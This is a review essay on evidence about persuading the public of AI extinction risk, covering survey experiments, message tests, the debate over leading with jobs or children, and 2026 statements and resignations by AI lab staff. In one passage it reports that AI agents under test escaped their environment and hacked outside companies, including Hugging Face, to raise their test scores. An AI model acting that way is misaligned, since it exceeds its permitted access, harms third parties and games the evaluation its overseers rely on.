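People's priorities are harder to shift. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues, and reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate sample of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but the median respondent said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In China the corresponding figures were 15% and 40%.

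Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. The comparison was meant to make them see how much larger the stakes of human extinction are. For extinction to become the top priority, they required a median probability of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. But when participants had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues like healthcare, the two halves answered almost identically.

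In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, the reasoning that leads many philosophers to prioritize preventing extinction. The lesson did not change participants' priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Both experiments date from early 2023 and dealt with extinction from any cause, with AI as one example. Their results fit The Argument's 2026 finding that American voters who expected AI to cause extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank AI as a top issue. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Many people may also feel that they owe more to those who are poor or ill today than to the future of humanity, a feeling that teaching them arithmetic does not address.

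### Testing arguments about AI

In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, ran one of the earliest tests of AI warnings. According to the organisation's *Paper Summary*, she surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten online surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and then answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did.

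Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. Before the warning, more than 90% did not mention AI or anything like it. Afterwards, between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the article or video, added AI to their list or moved it higher. This is unsurprising, since they had just read or watched something about AI, and it mostly shows that the subject was on their minds.

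The rise in the estimates is more interesting, but Georgiadis had no comparison group. Her participants may have guessed what she hoped to find, or given the question more thought the second time. She also did not follow up with them, so the study does not show how long the rise lasted.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the small research group AI Impacts, shows how much such details can matter. The group surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Some of the 21 said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

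When the researchers removed the counterarguments, the direction of the change reversed. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The size of the counterarguments' effect is uncertain, because the first round had few participants and the researchers compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to the two versions. But people outside a survey hear counterarguments, often from eminent scientists, so a test that leaves them out probably overstates how persuasive the warning is.

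In the main round, AI Impacts also tested a kind of placebo, a text presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments. It was one of the worst at raising estimates, though two of the real arguments did worse. The exact ranking means little with only about 45 people per argument, but some people will evidently change their estimates, and call a text persuasive, without having read any argument for danger.

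Some of the movement was not a response to the text. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. The share of people who "became more concerned" is therefore a poor measure. Georgiadis counted a higher estimate as a success and everything else as no effect. By that rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments worked on a fifth of the public, without mentioning the 15% whose estimates fell. The average change is a better measure because the rises and falls partly cancel out.

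The argument from expert opinion, which told people that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5%, was the least effective. The median participant started with an estimate of 11%, and a reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that an expert figure of 5% gave most people a reason to lower theirs. Campaigners who quote surveys of researchers to alarm the public might therefore be reassuring people instead.

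*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

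Critics often say that existential risk campaigns distract from problems like biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that the campaigns don't distract individual readers in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the distraction could still happen elsewhere, for example if governments and funders give more attention to speculative dangers, which an experiment on newspaper readers can't rule out.

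Optimistic messages can change opinion too. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment in a nationally representative survey, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. It is unclear whether the hopeful text raised support, the frightening text lowered it, or both. Still, campaigners should not expect to keep everything they gain when AI companies advertise the technology's benefits.

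### The Harvard talk

The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 heard a longer argument than any of these participants did. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, before the audience asked questions. Estimates rose even though the audience heard both sides, perhaps because Soares could answer each objection, whereas AI Impacts had listed counterarguments without replies.

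Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose by about six points, but Kestin and Soares give more prominence to the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. That jump looks large because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median can therefore move only in large steps, and a few people near the middle can move it by changing their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

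The survey's most obvious weakness is self-selection. This would not by itself produce a rise, since each person is compared only with their earlier self, but it limits who the result applies to. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction. They already rated the danger far higher than AI researchers had in 2023, and 93% of them agreed that it should be a global priority. They may have been unusually open to the argument, but their ratings may also have had less room to rise than those of sceptics, so the effect on the general public could be smaller or larger.

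Dropout between the two surveys is a more serious problem. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those did not answer the second. If twenty of those 40 found Soares unconvincing and left early, the comparison would exclude them, and the average change among the remaining respondents would overstate the effect on the whole audience.

Without a control group, we also can't know how the estimates would have changed without the talk. Dramatic news is unlikely to have broken during the hour, but people who have spent an hour thinking about a question may answer it differently whatever the speaker says. The music text at AI Impacts shows how little it takes to change people's answers. If more people had wanted to come than the hall could seat, the organisers could have drawn lots for the places and sent the same two surveys to everyone who applied. Any difference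 between the two groups' changes would then have been the effect of attending.

A control group would not have removed the pressure to agree. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but people can feel awkward about rejecting an argument even when nobody will know. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and the second survey came straight after he finished. A survey by an unconnected organisation a month later would have reduced the pressure and shown whether the change lasted.

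One of Kestin and Soares's results is hard to explain by politeness alone. People who said they had known a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, those who had known a moderate amount by 10, and those who had known a great deal by 3. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs. Politeness shouldn't depend on prior knowledge, so the pattern suggests that newcomers were learning something. However, the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the talk. People who found the talk eye-opening might well have decided afterward that they had known very little before, which would create the same pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

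If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, the age of these studies matters. Georgiadis's surveys came before the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, when very few people thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in April 2025, and even the Harvard talk was six months before the resignations and warnings of September 2026. Far more people have now heard the basic argument, so hearing it again will probably move them less than it moved Georgiadis's participants.

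## Should campaigners lead with extinction or with jobs and children?

Warnings about present or near-term harms that people can picture in their own lives do better in message tests than warnings about extinction. But many campaigners who use these warnings are mainly worried about extinction, and nobody has yet shown that people who join a campaign over jobs or children will go on to support policies to prevent loss of control over AI.

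### The case for everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, but they advise campaigners not to start with it. They argue that when voters care little about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, and that the technology industry is good at lobbying. Because voters rank AI low, they advise campaigners to connect it with issues voters already care about. They also note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement of 2023. Searches rose only in August 2025, with the news about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide followed conversations with a chatbot.

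An online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 MaxDiff questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

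Jobs had the highest average score, and children came second. The three messages about children also had the most similar scores, so a campaigner who chooses that theme is less likely to weaken it with the wrong wording. Existential risk came last. It ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and worst or second worst in most other demographic groups, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the worst theme in every group is an overstatement.

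Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These weapons could also cause a catastrophe, so the ranking doesn't show that Americans are indifferent to catastrophic risk. They seem to respond better to warnings of a catastrophe caused by a familiar weapon than of human extinction.

### What the scores can and cannot show

The survey showed respondents a message 63,780 times (1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. This table uses invented counts to show the usual MaxDiff score, which is best picks minus worst picks, divided by appearances.

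| Invented message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 1,200 | 500 | (1,200 − 500) / 3,540 = +0.20 |
| Weapons | 885 | 885 | (885 − 885) / 3,540 = 0 |
| Extinction, first version | 600 | 1,300 | (600 − 1,300) / 3,540 = −0.20 |
| Extinction, second version | 100 | 800 | (100 − 800) / 3,540 = −0.20 |

Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores average zero across all 18 messages, and some theme must come last even if every message persuades. Suppose a message about job losses would lead 12% of readers to write to a representative, and one about extinction would lead 11% to write. If most people find the jobs message slightly more compelling, they will pick it repeatedly, and extinction will score far lower despite producing almost as many letters.

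An average score also doesn't show how much people disagree. The two invented messages about extinction have the same score, but respondents picked the first as best six times as often. A candidate who needs a majority might avoid both, while a campaign group that needs a few thousand committed volunteers would want the first and wouldn't much mind who disliked it.

Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down the theme's average. This happened to mental health, where respondents disliked a message about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero. A poor message may have lowered the existential risk average too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the tactic used to present it.

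A more basic problem is that respondents only picked messages, without signing or writing anything. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone can find a message about job losses the most compelling of four and respond by signing up for a course rather than taking political action.

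The researchers also have a stake in the result. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI and had already picked jobs and children as promising themes after its five-country survey. A third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They fear extinction themselves, so they have no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail, but a replication by someone who expected the opposite result would be more convincing.

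### A British trial with a real petition

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act on an index. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

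The lab probably scaled the index so that the best theme would score 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 measures how it compares with the other harms, not how many readers it moved. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay reports this only for the whole sample, so campaigners can't tell whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

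Job losses did much worse here than in the American test, where they came first. The results may still be compatible, because the American list did not include the environment, and a message's rank depends on the alternatives. Extinction came last in both tests, which is harder to dismiss as an accident of wording.

The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, has its own interest in finding a message that works. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, it promised to advise at least two campaign groups on messaging and strategy. This gives it no reason to find that messages about extinction fail. The lab also concedes in the proposal that messages that succeed in an experiment may not mobilise anyone outside it.

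The essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This is weak evidence about which message works better, because signing a petition takes a minute and the signatories were defending their own town against a project they had a good chance of stopping. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, which seems to describe the same march, PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and the two groups were present in equal numbers. If so, about half of the 300 marched over existing harms.

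Extinction may also do badly partly because campaigners describe it so abstractly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others described real harms from news reports. The researchers think it did better because readers could picture one person suffering.

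*Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study by Noah Wilson, offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. This figure deserves little weight because he had no control group and relied on people's own reports of whether the text had affected them. The most effective text was a story about people gradually losing control of AI, but with 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be chance. Storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk when Trippenbach and colleagues tested it, but their messages were only one line long, which left little room for a story.

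### The case for saying it plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that campaigners have drawn the wrong conclusion from years of timid communication, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. He says listeners will treat extinction as an embarrassing thing to believe in if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious danger that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also acknowledge.

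Soares uses "courage" to mean stating what you think the main problem is, not being rude or certain. He approves of telling someone "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death". He disapproves of people who fear superintelligence but warn only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. He also dislikes hearing people argue that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention when they think the chance is large. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate can follow his advice by saying so without apology.

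One of Soares's examples is a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but even the boldest only suggested that future AI might help Iran to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried that AI might improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years. The other guests had been softening their message, though the official was already more alarmed than they dared to sound.

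Soares's other main evidence is the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, also recommended it.

Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities he emailed replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public, which suggests that they thought their voters or colleagues were less ready for it than he does. Five out of seven is still a surprisingly good result for a book with that title. But those people think about disasters for a living and had a whole book to read, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues tested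 single sentences on ordinary Americans. Plain talk of extinction could well persuade an official over dinner but have little effect on a stranger who reads one line about it on a screen.

Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped to draft it, concluded that a milder bill might have survived. Soares, who had advised the drafters to talk openly about extinction, concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry. He admits the episode fits both views. The friend was later impressed by the book's endorsements, but pointed out that the success of speaking openly in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

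A LessWrong commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that speakers should not sound ashamed, but warned them against acting as if their beliefs were obvious. A listener who finds the claim strange may decide that the speaker is a fanatic, or feel too foolish to ask why anyone believes it. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners already think. Advocates can therefore follow his advice and still explain themselves patiently, though a slogan is too short for that.

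In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that there is probably no time to spend years leading people from familiar problems to superintelligence. If they are right, a strategy that begins with jobs could eventually persuade people to worry about superintelligence, but not soon enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### The honesty objection

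A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone might knock on a mother's door and ask her to sign a petition about chatbots and children, because a survey showed that parents respond to that issue. Even if everything he says is true, she may still feel deceived when she learns why he came, because she would have listened differently if she had known.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that leading with concerns one considers secondary is dishonest and also fails. People make worse arguments for things they consider secondary, and listeners notice. Soares thinks this happened with SB 1047, whose supporters asked for annual reports, which was odd if they believed that everyone might die. Listeners who notice such a mismatch may conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and trust him less on every subject.

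Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who opposes AI regulation, makes a similar complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn it against AI, and cites a large British message test as an example. Campaigners were never likely to persuade Ng, but message tests are often public, so he can show undecided people how campaigners chose their words.

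Campaigners who favour everyday harms reply that choosing what to say first is not the same as hiding the rest. The title *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* leaves room to raise extinction later. Many of these campaigners also care about job losses and children for their own sake, and nobody expects a politician to open every speech with her deepest fear. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that extinction is his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Sherman is not keeping this secret, since he said it to a magazine, but the parents he hopes to recruit may never read it.

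This reply works for a campaigner who would readily explain his main worry if asked, but not for one who hopes nobody will ask. Soares is closer to the first campaigner than his rhetoric suggests. He is happy for an advocate to tell a sceptical senator what she believes and then work with him where their interests overlap. He objects when she works with the senator without telling him what she believes.

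A campaign that conceals its focus on extinction could lose supporters when they find out. One commenter on the essay on first sentences thinks the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong, but is seriously concerned about smaller harms from AI. He would not join a movement that was only about extinction, but he would join one about harms that are already visible. If a campaign recruited him to oppose those harms and then turned out to be mainly about extinction, he would probably leave and tell others why. The London march avoided this problem because PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together under their own names, so each could be open about its main concern and recruit people who shared it.

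### Would support won on jobs carry over?

For campaigners who fear extinction, leading with jobs helps only if it eventually produces policies that make extinction less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can. A scandal about chatbots and suicide could lead a government to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same powers and expertise against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause.

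Whether campaigning on jobs and children also reduces catastrophic risk depends on the laws it produces. Compulsory testing before release would catch both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that helps to design a pathogen, if the testers look for both. Age limits on chatbots and retraining for people who lose their jobs would do nothing about the pathogen. Even compulsory testing could miss a loss of control, because a company may run its most powerful system internally for months before releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the remedies overlap somewhat, but think governments are extremely unlikely to respond adequately to superintelligence without discussing it.

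Trippenbach and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a campaign about everyday harms could end with parental controls or warning labels that satisfy the public and change little else. Campaigners would have to continue after the first victory and present each scandal as a sign that AI in general needs governing.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped to produce a law that covers far more than such material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But the law has mostly expanded to similar harms from other kinds of online content, not to catastrophic risk. It was also slow, since Russell died in 2017 and Parliament did not pass the Act until 2023. The essay itself calls the step from everyday harms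 to the governance of the most advanced AI unproven.

In 2025, California regulated companion chatbots and, in the same session, passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators can therefore deal with both kinds of harm at once, but this isn't evidence that concern about chatbots helped the catastrophic risk law pass.

The two aims may conflict. An office worker who fears for her job might be content with a tax on automation while companies continue to build more powerful systems. A builder who works on data centres might support safety rules but oppose a halt to AI development, because it would also stop his work. The commentator Anton Leicht expects something like this. He told Transformer that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns could end up dropping existential risk, which he said should be central to it. He also fears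 that such a movement could damage the experts' credibility.

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, considers this an excuse for avoiding politics. He argues that Congress will pass something about AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will shape it. A small movement can't outspend the industry, so it needs allies who vote. McCoy's argument about power is stronger than Leicht's, but allies are useful to people who fear extinction only if they will also support a bill about superintelligence. Neither McCoy nor Leicht has evidence on whether they would.

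### Does talk of extinction crowd out everyday harms?

Campaigners would not have to choose between extinction and harms to jobs and children if people could worry about both. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The main evidence against this kind of complaint is Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines.

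The researchers ran the three experiments in 2024 with participants recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. Each group read five headlines on one topic, either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

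In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. They therefore asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment, and about capability, likelihood and impact in the third.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second rise could be chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

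One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered dozens of hypotheses, and testing that many is likely to produce a few striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the change was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, though a small one is still possible. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate about the two kinds of risk should not be "either-or".

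*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws the broader lesson stated in its title. If that holds generally, campaigners can mention extinction without harming a campaign about jobs. But campaigners who lead with jobs in order to prevent extinction need reading about everyday harms to make people more willing to act against loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of headlines about existential risk.

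### A test that would settle it

Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment also recorded whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development. Comparing signature rates between those who read about extinction and those who read about immediate harms would be an easy first step. It would not settle the dispute, because almost anyone can support responsible development, whatever they are worried about.

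A better experiment would offer participants two letters to send to their representative, in random order. In one, they would ask for protection for workers and children, and in the other, for a law that forbids companies to train more powerful systems without independent approval. Before seeing the letters, each participant would read one text, about jobs, children, extinction, jobs followed by extinction, or something unrelated to AI. The texts would be equally long and vivid, and Trippenbach and Soares would each approve the ones for their own side, so that neither could blame a poor result on bad writing. The researchers would count the letters participants sent, not the ones they said they would send.

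Such an experiment would have to be large. If 5% of one group and 7% of another send a letter, researchers need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would take 11,000 people, about as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited in total.

A month later, the researchers would tell a random half of each group that the campaign's organisers are mainly worried about extinction, then invite everyone to write another letter. If the people who had read only about jobs stop writing once they learn this, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the tactic backfires. If they keep writing, the honesty objection remains a moral one but not a practical one.

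The first round would test whether support carries over from one issue to another. Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy works only if people who read about jobs or children send more of both letters than people who read about extinction. But the first group might send more letters about workers and children, while the second sends more about powerful systems. Campaigners would then have to decide which law they want before choosing a message.

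## Whose warnings are believed, and what do real incidents add?

Americans have little trust in AI companies, and warnings from the people who run them persuade only part of the public. A plain account of something an AI system has already done seems to persuade more people, but the evidence comes from a few focus groups.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and hacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The research firm Engagious was then testing messages about AI risk and added the incident to its script.

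Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and it horrified many of them. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

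The script that worked best, with men and women of both ideologies, went in this order:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as an emerging problem.
3. Future dangers: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Six policies: government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

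This order avoids part of the dispute about everyday harms. The script starts with jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues advise, but the campaigner goes on to state his fear of catastrophe, so no one who hears the whole script could accuse him of hiding it.

The incident probably increased belief in the danger more than it increased support for policy. In July, participants already supported the six policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

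Engagious credits the incident with the improvement, but it also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction. Either change could have made the August groups more receptive. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Engagious did not assign participants to the two scripts at random, and in groups this small a few unusually sceptical people can change the result. Participants disbelieved much of a rival script about AI's benefits, but Engagious calls that script's arguments weak, and the industry would presumably have written a better one.

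The main finding is still believable, because an incident requires less trust. Someone who hears that Altman is worried has to decide whether to believe him, but she can judge a break-in for herself. The appeal to expert opinion was also the weakest argument in the AI Impacts experiment. Even Altman, who had discussed the dangers of AI for years, seems to have reacted differently to the event. Axios reports that he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

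Polls show that AI companies are poorly placed to ask for trust. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31%. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic ran through YouGov in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*.

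These questions are about who should make decisions, though, and people can believe a warning from someone they would never put in charge. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Musk's warnings about AI made an impression on many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

### Developers who warn about their own product

AI companies and their staff issued two prominent warnings in the summer of 2026. The first was *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI may become able to design its own successors before most institutions are ready. They report that by May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. They write that if AI took over the whole process, people might lose control of it.

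Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. They expect Anthropic would use it if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. Checking is hard because a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo. They say Anthropic could pause alone at once, but that this would mainly change which company led.

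Later accounts left out some of these conditions. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) said the company "urges a global pause on development". In China, a Fudan University commentary, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), described the document as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Anyone who read only these accounts would think Anthropic wanted an immediate pause, and would reasonably ask why it had not paused its own work first.

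Clark explained the purpose of such publications in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), saying the best approach was to "give people a sense of what's coming". If that was the aim, the simplified headlines may have served it well enough, but they also made the company look more hypocritical than its actual position did.

The second warning came on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's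 head of AI safety.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. The total later reached about 1,400. According to a tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), based on LinkedIn headcounts, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the statement, but many probably do unrelated jobs or had not yet seen it.

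Nate Soares thought the statement played the danger down. It opens with the claim that AI could help create a dramatically better future, though that outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, and who begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would take it to mean incidents like the Hugging Face hack, while signatories could privately take it to mean the end of humanity.

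The blogger thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but considers this deliberate and right, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less prominent signatories. The signatories' comments support him. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to slow down to survive, while a colleague who also signed said he was not in favour of stopping. The statement is therefore good evidence that many developers want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence of how many fear extinction.

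### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic after three years of training AI models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

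*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he argued the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

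Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him the same night: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" By his estimate, the risk of this happening within ten years was above 10%, and he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about later, self-improving ones. The Daily Wire quoted this qualification, but several other news reports left it out.

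Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the company's more senior employees were generally more concerned. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that he published a plan to keep building.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this response with the responses to earlier resignations. The last figure for Coxon comes from paddo.

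| Who resigned | When | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days; 169 million by 13 September |

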